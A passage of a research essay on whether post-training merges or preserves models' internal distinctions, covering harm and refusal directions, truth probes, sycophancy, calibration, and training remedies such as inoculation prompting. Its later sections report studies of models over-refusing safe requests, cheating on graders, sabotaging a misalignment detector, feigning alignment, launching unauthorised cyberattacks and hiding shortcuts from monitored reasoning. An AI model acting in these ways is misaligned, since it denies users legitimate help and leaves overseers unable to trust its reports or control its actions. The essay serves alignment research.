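A model that refuses harmful requests might represent the harm itself, or only whether it is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) told these apart by reading chat models' activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the formatting that ends the user's turn. When a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request was closer to its activity on other harmful requests, but its activity at the end of the prompt was closer to that on requests it accepts.

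The two properties also have different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Pushing a model's activity along either direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post about the work, objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly produces the words models use when refusing. The objection makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but the change to "Certainly" is still good evidence that the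 harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. This training gives harmful and harmless requests the same target. The models stopped refusing, but their internal signal of harmfulness reportedly stayed largely unchanged. The gap in the two-unit network that started with a larger representation than readout similarly stayed largely unchanged.

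*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar result. After fine-tuning on a few examples had damaged models' refusals, a probe trained on the undamaged versions still separated harmful from benign prompts, with an AUC of 0.892 to 0.997 in 24 tests on Llama and 0.750 to 0.995 in 72 tests on six models. But with its old threshold, the probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 tests.

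The damage may have compressed the distinction somewhat. Llama's lowest AUC corresponds to a d′ of 1.75, compared with at least 2.44 before the damage, so the old probe lost at least 28% of its separation in that case. Only a retrained probe could show whether the distinction had shrunk or moved. The figures also make the probe look better than it is, because the researchers tested it on the same prompts they had trained it on, and a classifier given only the words reached 0.834 to 0.846.

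Ordinary training can have the same effect as training that targets refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), models fine-tuned to act as agents failed to refuse harmful tasks, yet a probe's average score over the text of those tasks still indicated harm. That score alone is weak evidence, since harmless tasks might score just as high. But adding a prefix to the agents' replies brought back refusals without retraining, which suggests the agents had kept the information.

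Standard instruction tuning rewards models for treating harmful requests differently, and it may widen the gap between them and harmless ones. In the four model families that Tsatsos tested, probes trained on the instruction-tuned models achieved a d′ about 10% to 30% higher than probes trained on the base models. But when the base-model probes were applied to models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, they flagged 38% to 68% of requests that only sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Their AUC on this test changed by no more than 0.042, so the two kinds of request probably remained about as separable, but the scores had shifted relative to a fixed threshold.

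A model's refusals may also draw on only part of what it represents about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) transplanted activity between matched requests in OLMo-3. The transplants had about two-thirds of the possible effect on the model's explicit judgement of harm, but only about a quarter of the possible effect on its refusals.

### True or false

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruct version of it and with a Tülu 3 model made from it and trained only through the SFT stage. They used simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and took the difference between the model's average internal activity on true statements and on false ones as the truth direction. They then built a probe on five sets of statements and used it to classify the statements in a sixth as true or false.

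The base model's probe worked on both tuned models, with accuracy between 2.3 percentage points below and 3.8 points above that of probes built on the tuned models. The base model's truth direction could also switch a tuned model's answer between "true" and "false" about as effectively as the tuned model's own direction. So for simple statements, post-training kept the distinction between true and false, and that distinction still affected the output. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

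The direction that controls refusal carried over much less well. Meta's instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. The direction changed less after SFT alone, since adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Meta's instruct model differs from the base model in its data and in several stages of training, so we can't attribute the change to any one objective.

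Truth is harder to detect when a model gives a wrong answer to please someone. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected such cases by asking models science questions twice, the second time with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a sycophantic lie.

In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and 0.59, and the corresponding d′ fell by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.43 and 0.32. But a probe trained on every kind of statement, including these lies, performed well on all of them in the 70B chat model. That model therefore still encoded the information, but in a form that a lie detector trained only on plain facts would mostly miss.

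Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows only that the two differences occur together, and the public models again differ in more than one way. It is also unclear whether the models use the direction that works for every kind of statement. Pushing activity along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of statement raised confidence in correct answers.

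Fine-tuning can also change how two surviving distinctions relate to each other. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) followed a model through four stages of an open training recipe as it checked claims posted by people with different jobs. In the base model, the direction for a poster's status pointed partly away from the direction for "false" (cosine −0.24), but this relation disappeared from supervised fine-tuning onwards. The effect on verdicts was small. Changes of verdict favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points in the base model and were balanced after training. Probes for the poster's job would not have revealed either change, because they were almost perfectly accurate at every stage.

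### Believed or merely asserted

A model can represent a fact correctly and still say something else. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shop in which an AI assistant helps a customer choose a product. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant had private information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another third, it had private information that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, acting as the assistant, claimed that the product had the feature before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

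| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the assistant much readier to claim that the feature was present, and it also made those claims track the facts less closely. Sensitivity, measured by d′, fell from 2.34 to 1.55 between "present" and "absent", and from 1.96 to 1.00 between "present" and "no information". The claims still depended on the facts to some extent.

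To find out whether the model's beliefs had changed as well, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its answer as its belief, p. They compared this with its explicit claims, y, where 1 means "true" and 0 means "false":

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's commitment to reporting the truth had weakened more than its knowledge of the truth had.

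One weakness of the index is that it also depends on how often the model says "true". If the model's average belief is one standard deviation higher for the claims it calls true than for those it calls false, the index is 0.5 when it calls half of them true and 0.7 when it calls 90% of them true. The "belief" and the claim are both outputs, so this experiment didn't examine the representation directly. Still, if the multiple-choice answers track the facts, the distinction has survived but has less effect on the assistant's claims.

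Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a similar separation in the attention heads of twelve models, the components that move information between tokens. Many of the heads that responded most to false statements also responded most when a user stated a false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model evidently had another way to judge statements and needed these heads mainly to avoid agreeing with users' false beliefs.

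Training changed sycophancy far more than it changed these signals. Pandey used DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers to make two models less sycophantic, with training on neutral pairs as a control. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. The training changed the AUC of probes transferred between users' errors and false statements by less than 0.026. This training rewarded the models for using the distinction, while Zephyr 7B, a public model trained from Mistral 7B with DPO, is closer to a case where training ignores it. Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, but the correlation between attention heads' importance for the two tasks barely changed (0.848, compared with 0.846 in Mistral).

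Pandey's probes for users' errors detected false statements fairly well in three of the models (AUC 0.83 to 0.85), but Ying and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. The two studies measured different things. Pandey read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, where it reflects whether the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues read it during the model's answer, where it reflects whether the model has given in to the user.

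A model's outputs can also become a less accurate reflection of its internal representations when training doesn't reward pleasing people. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an OLMo-3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on computer code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of probes refitted during training showed no detectable trend. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the information stayed constant. In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, SFT reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised the probe's accuracy from 79% to 95%.

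### Known or guessed

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training had made the model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this pattern as still typical. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF damage that calibration even when accuracy improves.

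*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident wrong answers through the training stages of Tülu 3. Their share of all answers rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after SFT. In the Llama and Mistral families it studied, DPO and RLVR then increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy improved, but a measure of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That test used eight answers to each problem from a single competition, and the model was already badly calibrated before training.

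A poorly calibrated model can still give its reliable answers higher confidence than its guesses. Suppose training doubles the log-odds of every answer. Confidence of 60% then becomes 69%, and confidence of 80% becomes 94%. The model is now overconfident, but its more reliable answers still rank higher, so an overseer could correct the scale. If training instead moved every answer to 94%, the confidence scores would no longer help an overseer identify guesses. Confident errors can become more common in both cases. *The Alignment Paradox* found that probabilities became sharper at each stage, which would fit the first case.

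But some results suggest more than a change of scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that tuned models are overconfident in their own answers and less confident in the same answers when a user supplies them. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version. Whether an answer is right doesn't depend on who gave it or how the question was worded, so both effects add noise to the confidence score. This noise makes the gap between right and wrong answers smaller relative to the spread of scores, at least in the output.

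The mechanism behind the change in confidence is still unclear. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, units that make a model's probability distribution more or less peaked without changing which token ranks first. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the change.

Models can learn to report their confidence better. Before reinforcement learning, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to state a confidence based on how often they had answered each training question correctly. This step improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones with five reinforcement learning methods, with no loss of accuracy. The models may have already represented how likely they were to be right and learned to report it, or they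 may have learned it from the new targets. Comparing probes for correctness before and after the original post-training would help show whether that training had compressed the distinction between right and wrong answers or left it unused.

### Kinds of agreement

An overseer may need to tell different kinds of sycophancy apart, because giving in on a fact spreads an error, while adopting a user's opinion may only make the model less independent. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether two tuned models represent these behaviours differently. They used 1,000 conversations about facts and 1,000 about opinions. The assistant first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained probes to detect whether the model gave in. The table gives the probes'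 AUC.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A probe trained on factual sycophancy kept about 91% of the available separation (measured by d′) on opinion sycophancy in Gemma, but only 20% in Llama. The directions that controlled the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A monitor for factual sycophancy might therefore also catch most opinion sycophancy in Gemma but miss much of it in Llama.

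Treating the two kinds of sycophancy separately also made them easier to reduce. When Baez and colleagues adjusted Llama's activity along a single combined direction, they could at best cut sycophancy to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling the answers. With a separate direction for each, they cut it to 9% and 7%.

These experiments included no base models, so they can't show whether fine-tuning merged the two behaviours in Gemma or separated them in Llama. Pandey also found nearly perpendicular directions for false beliefs and opinions in every model tested, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value. The opinion prompts contrasted agreement with disagreement and involved no pushback, which may be why this result differs from the one for Gemma 3.

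Such differences may not show in behaviour alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used prompts to produce three modes of sycophancy. AI judges that saw only the answers identified the mode about 58% of the time, while probes on the model's internal activity reached 100% from layer 14 onwards. Some of the probes' success may come from the personas in the prompts. In scenarios without personas, probes at layer 18 were 96.7% accurate, though they could still have picked up differences between the scenarios.

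Other studies compare sycophantic behaviour across stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that base models rarely give up a correct answer when a user simply challenges it, but that post-trained models do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 base and post-trained models and warns that the rate of changed answers depends on both how far a user's claim moves the model and how strongly the model favoured its answer beforehand. For example, a claim that lowers an answer's log-odds by 2 flips an answer that started at 1 but not one that started at 3. The paper finds that post-training changes that initial preference far more than it changes the effect of the claim, so users' claims may move a more sycophantic model about as much as they did before. These findings concern outputs. Wang and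 colleagues did track the internal directions for sycophancy through SFT and DPO, but they treated sycophancy as one behaviour.

### Variety of concepts

People associate different things with the same word, and a model can lose that variety even if every answer it gives is reasonable. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of 7-billion-weight models. Only one model in each pair had preference training, which used feedback from people or from AI. Each model named the colour it most associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people.

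Answers from two people differ about as much as two answers from the same person if everyone shares one concept of a word, and more if people have different concepts. For real people, the average gap between these two kinds of variation was 15.8 on a scale of perceived colour difference. A second test used judgements of which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. These judgements gave an estimate of the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

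No model's answers were as varied as people's, whether the researchers gave it different personas, added unrelated text to the prompt or made its choice of words more random. The preference-trained models generally gave less varied answers than their counterparts without that training. Murthy and colleagues measured only answers, so the models may still represent associations that they rarely produce.

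The pairs also differ in how well they isolate preference training. Tülu 2 and its DPO version are consecutive stages of one recipe, so comparing them isolates it fairly well. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, so their supervised training differed too. The comparison between the Llama 2 base model and its chat version combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

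## How do merged distinctions show in edge cases?

Treating two situations alike does harm only when they require different behaviour. This happens in edge cases, where an input is near a boundary or of a kind rare in training, and the right behaviour depends on a distinction the model neglects. Because such inputs are rare, a model can fail on them and still score well on average, as medical image classifiers do with unlabelled subgroups.

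Several well-known failures look like the result of merged distinctions, but researchers haven't shown that the model's representations merged in any of them. Models refuse safe requests, misbehave widely after narrow training, go from cheating to other misconduct, and take shortcuts without mentioning them. In each case the training signal failed to separate two situations that call for different behaviour. However, some of the research results are hard to reconcile with merged representations.

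### Safe requests that sound harmful

Safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. If the training data contain few safe requests with alarming words, a model that refuses every request containing such words scores as well as one that refuses only harmful requests. But when someone asks how to kill a computer process, only the first model refuses.

*XSTest* (2023) calls the habit of refusing safe requests exaggerated safety. Its researchers read each model's answers to safe prompts and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. An answer that only offered alternatives counted as a full refusal. In one example of partial refusal, the model warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe, then suggests ways to pass the time there. The model must have understood the idiom to make those suggestions. The distinction between killing time and killing someone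 has therefore survived, but it affects only the suggestions and not the warning.

Work from 2025 and 2026 on models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal. In Tsatsos's models, further training shifted old probes' scores relative to their threshold, but the two kinds of request remained about as separable as before.

Researchers can detect such a shift from behaviour alone if they also test harmful requests. In this invented example, two fine-tuned models refuse the same share of safe requests for different reasons.

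| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses safe requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80% | 8% | 2.25 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 98% | 40% | 2.31 |
| Fine-tuned model B | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |

Model A has become more likely to refuse any request, but its refusals separate the two kinds of request as well as before. Model B's refusals separate them much less well. Only Model B may have merged the distinction, and even its representation of the distinction might be intact, with its refusals no longer depending on it.

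Excessive refusal has two other plausible causes. The model may be imitating a surface pattern in its training data, where certain words usually come before a refusal, or it may have seen too few safe requests containing those words to learn to answer them. One way to distinguish these causes from merging is to fine-tune the model on a few dozen safe requests that contain "kill" and then test it on safe requests that contain "shoot" or "blow up". If the model still represents harm separately from wording, it should need few examples and improve on the new words too. If the distinction is gone, the model is more likely to learn an exception for one word at a time.

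### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

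An assistant can write flawed code because a teacher asked for an example, or hide a flaw in a program for someone who wants safe code. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the code in both cases, and the loss doesn't measure the assistant's reasons for writing it. Yet the two kinds of training had very different effects. This is hard to explain by merging, because if the model couldn't tell a requested flaw from a hidden one, the teaching context should have made no difference.

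Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose instead that the model takes the training data as a sign of malicious intent and shifts away from its usual helpful persona. A simple calculation shows how context could matter if this is right. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance of acting as a helpful assistant and a 1% chance of acting as a malicious one. The malicious assistant inserts a flaw half the time, and the helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious assistant to 34%, and after two, to 96%. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw and both assistants would supply it equally often, the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it favours changes that make the training answers more probable, and a change of persona may be the easiest.

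Tan and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks, and on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They then asked each model eight open questions, 100 times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 50. Even the models trained on unpopular tastes gave some misaligned answers, while those trained on popular tastes gave none.

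The result for tastes makes it harder to explain emergent misalignment as a model generalising from harmful examples, because unpopular tastes harm nobody. The model could still have adopted a persona that likes whatever other people dislike. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Erosion by fine-tuning in general can't fully explain the misalignment, because fine-tuning on secure code or popular tastes didn't cause it. Insecure code might erode safety training more because it rewards behaviour that this training had discouraged.

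Researchers could compare these explanations by training one copy of a model on flaws that users requested and another on flaws they didn't. After each stage of training, they would fit new probes for whether the user had asked for the flaw and whether an answer helps or harms the user. If fine-tuning merges distinctions, one of these two should shrink in the misaligned copy but not in the other copy. If the persona account is right, both distinctions should survive, and shifting the model's internal activity along a single direction should restore good behaviour on unrelated topics.

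### Inoculation prompting

One possible remedy is to change the context of the training examples, and so what they appear to mean. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. The answers in the examples stay the same, but an answer that used to look like unprompted misconduct now looks like obedience, so the prompt restores a distinction that the original data left out.

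Tan and colleagues first showed this with harmless traits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers to math problems that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters, so the data didn't indicate whether the model should learn the language, the capitals or both. When the training prompt said that the model always responds in Spanish, and a later prompt asked it only to be helpful and concise, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English. When the training prompt mentioned capitals instead, 96% were in normally capitalised Spanish. Without the request to be concise, the share of capitalised English answers was only 35%.

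The proposed explanation for the method is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the cross-entropy loss falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Training then has little left to change, so it pushes the model less towards speaking Spanish in general.

Tan and colleagues tested the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three datasets, and on the insecure code dataset it brought them close to zero. The models still wrote insecure code. A prompt that described subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

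Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on several training signals that miss a distinction, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer, so the data rewarded passing the test rather than solving the problem. They then checked the model's new programs on two hidden tests as well as the visible one. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example hard-coded the answer. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the difference between the training and test prompts can't explain the result alone.

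In another experiment, the user always proposed a correct answer to a math problem and the model learned to agree. On such data, a model scores the same whether it agrees because the user is right or agrees with everyone. Ordinary training made the model endorse wrong answers. Most prompts that told the model during training that the user was correct reduced this, but their wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

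Part of the prompts' protection may come from particular words rather than from their meaning. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt calling the assistant malicious worked much better than one calling it evil. They also studied models that picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. A prompt about hating owls prevented this as effectively as one about loving owls, while a prompt about loving birds had no effect.

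Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But elicitation can't be the full mechanism, because some prompts protected the Qwen model even though none made it cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts in its emergent misalignment experiments also often failed to elicit the behaviour they described, perhaps because the original model refused harmful instructions.

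Inoculation also does not remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues could easily bring back misaligned answers from an inoculated model by telling it that it was evil. Similarly, models trained on the teaching version of the insecure code still wrote insecure code, and they sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity. The original model never did so with that prompt. The context had tied the misbehaviour to certain prompts, so the models were still using the distinction.

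One result does resemble a merged distinction. The prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" both brought back some misaligned answers in the inoculated model. The model may no longer distinguish the two instructions, or it may have learned to misbehave at any mention of code security. A probe could test whether the model still represents the instructions differently. If it does, researchers could swap the activations that encode the difference and see whether the answers change.

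### Cheating that spreads

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a reward by doing the task or by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the grader. A program that passes the tests gets the same reward either way. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns from such training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments.

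After the model learned to cheat, it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming.

Prompts that allowed cheating during training greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while strict warnings against cheating made it worse. The calculation for insecure code gives the same pattern. If a ban makes a helpful assistant ten times less likely to cheat, a single cheat raises the probability of the malicious assistant to 83%, compared with 34% without the ban. Since the prompts changed the outcome, the model must have represented whether it had permission, even though the reward didn't depend on it. Here too,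 the evidence favours a learned persona over a merged distinction. Anthropic says it now uses permissive prompts when training Claude, as a safeguard against cheating it fails to detect.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes another route: by exploiting one weakness after another, a model learns to pursue whatever the evaluator can be made to reward. The model in a later Anthropic experiment fits this description better than that of a generally malicious persona. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never attempted an unauthorised attack. But where there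 was no clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

In one simulation, the model learned that it had access to the real internet and that it was not permitted to attack targets outside the exercise. It attacked an outside system even though it had described that system as real in its written reasoning. This looks most like a case where the model had the distinction between permitted and forbidden targets but didn't use it.

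A model could also cheat out of fixed habit or because it misreads what the user wants. *Why do models task game* tested these possibilities by changing what models believed about their situation. DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A fixed habit wouldn't change with those beliefs.

A change in behaviour after a change in belief can have several causes. OpenAI gives the example of training a model to believe that graders prefer one style of code. If the model then uses that style, it may have adopted it to please the grader, it may have concluded that users like the style too, or the training may simply have made the style more salient. OpenAI therefore gives the grader and another authority opposite preferences and observes which one the model follows. The same design could test whether a model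 has merged what the grader rewards with what the user wants. A model that reliably sides with the grader must still distinguish the two, because a model that had merged them could not consistently side with either.

Cheating is not an inevitable result of current training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

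### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A model could avoid the penalty either by taking no shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

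Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

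If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall in hacking language would then have come from briefer or vaguer mentions, or from answers in which the model took no shortcut. This is a rough estimate, since features associated with hacking are not a count of hacks. But an overseer who relied only on the language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

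In this case, the training signal clearly scored two different situations alike. A control run without the reasoning visible suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop writing about its shortcuts, since the model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also stopped representing its shortcuts as shortcuts. Only ceasing to write about them would be a much smaller change, because the penalty acts directly on the words.

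Other pressures can make a model's reasoning stop matching its behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute trained open models that knew about weaknesses in a coding environment and had instructions not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The institute's *Preliminary investigation* compares two such runs, one of which used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting version. The model trained with the penalty cheated while its reasoning did not match what it did, whereas the reasoning of the model trained without it did match. One possible reason is that the starting model is unlikely to write plans to cheat, so the KL penalty discourages the trained model from writing them.

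A penalty on the final answer can have a similar effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) describes training Qwen3 4B to solve puzzles while penalising certain words in its output. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Google's control run makes this explanation of the Gemini result less likely, provided both runs treated final answers the same way.

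To test for merging, researchers could train probes to tell shortcuts from real solutions using the model's activity as it writes the solution. They would train new probes on the model from the start of the run and the model from the end, then compare how well they work. They should test the probes on shortcuts the model doesn't mention, because a probe that only detects words about hacking would fail on those. If the probes work as well at the end as at the start, the model has kept the distinction and only its written reports have changed. Repeating the run with different penalties would show what causes the model's silence about shortcuts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for studying that cause by measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common.

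### Separating merging from its rivals

The same few explanations compete in all of these cases, and they make different predictions about a model after fine-tuning.

| Explanation | Retrained probes for the neglected distinction | Change in behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged representation | d′ falls further than for unrelated distinctions | Restoring the old difference in activity corrects the errors |
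| Learned persona | d′ as before | One prompt or direction changes behaviour on many unrelated topics |
| Surface features | d′ as before, or low from the start | New wording with the same meaning removes the errors |
| Lack of examples | d′ as before | A few contrasting examples correct the errors, including on new topics |

Testing the first row requires an intervention as well as a probe. Researchers can run the same request through the original and the fine-tuned model, and copy the original's position along the distinction's direction into the fine-tuned model. For example, the fine-tuned model might wrongly refuse to explain how to kill a process. If it answers after this change, and copying positions along random directions has no such effect, the lost difference probably caused the refusal. If it still refuses, either the refusal has another cause or the fine-tuned model no longer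 uses that direction.

Versions of the model saved throughout training would provide a further check. If merging causes the errors, d′ should fall before the errors appear or at the same time, and the errors should occur on the requests whose representations have moved closest together. An average over all requests could miss the merging, because a model might keep most harmful and harmless requests far apart and merge only the few pairs with nearly identical wording.

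## Can training be arranged to keep the distinctions?

Developers can reward the model for keeping a distinction if they know which one is at risk. Otherwise, they can only limit how far the whole model changes, or hope that the model still has the distinction but doesn't use it, and read it out later.

### When the developer knows the distinction

The most direct remedy is to use finer labels, which give the two situations different targets. In the two-unit network, fine-tuning that demanded the same score T for true claims and equally convincing false ones added (wh)² to the loss, where h is the height of the claims and w is the readout's weight on it. Suppose instead that true claims should score T + 2 and false ones T − 2. The loss becomes:

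loss = (m − T)² + (wh − 2)²

The gradient now pushes wh towards 2 instead of 0. The original network had h = 2 and w = 1, so wh is already 2 and training doesn't change the network's distinction. But the loss depends only on the product wh, so a network could still compress h and enlarge w to match.

Finer labels also fail if an easier cue earns the same reward, as colour did in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. If every harmful request in the data is long and every harmless one is short, a model can learn length instead of harm. Contrasting pairs reduce this problem, because the two items in a pair differ in the distinction and in as little else as possible. The usual logistic loss scores the difference between their outputs:

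loss = −ln σ((m + wh) − (m − wh)) = −ln σ(2wh)

The shared part of the score, m, cancels out, so only the distinction can lower the loss. The push on the output gap is proportional to σ(−2wh), which is 0.40 when the two scores differ by 0.4 and 0.02 when they differ by 4. It is therefore strongest for pairs that the model has nearly merged. (Training on words that contain the two sounds similarly restored part of the English r–l contrast in Japanese adults.)

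A third option is to add a prediction task. A second readout, with its own weight v, learns to report the distinction while the main readout learns the new task. If the main labels still treat both kinds of claim alike, the loss is:

loss = (m − T)² + (wh)² + (vh − 2)²

This is lowest when w is 0 and vh is 2. The added task therefore keeps the distinction in the representation and gives overseers a way to monitor it, but the model's main answers still don't depend on it. Inoculation prompting works differently, by stating the missing difference in the training prompt.

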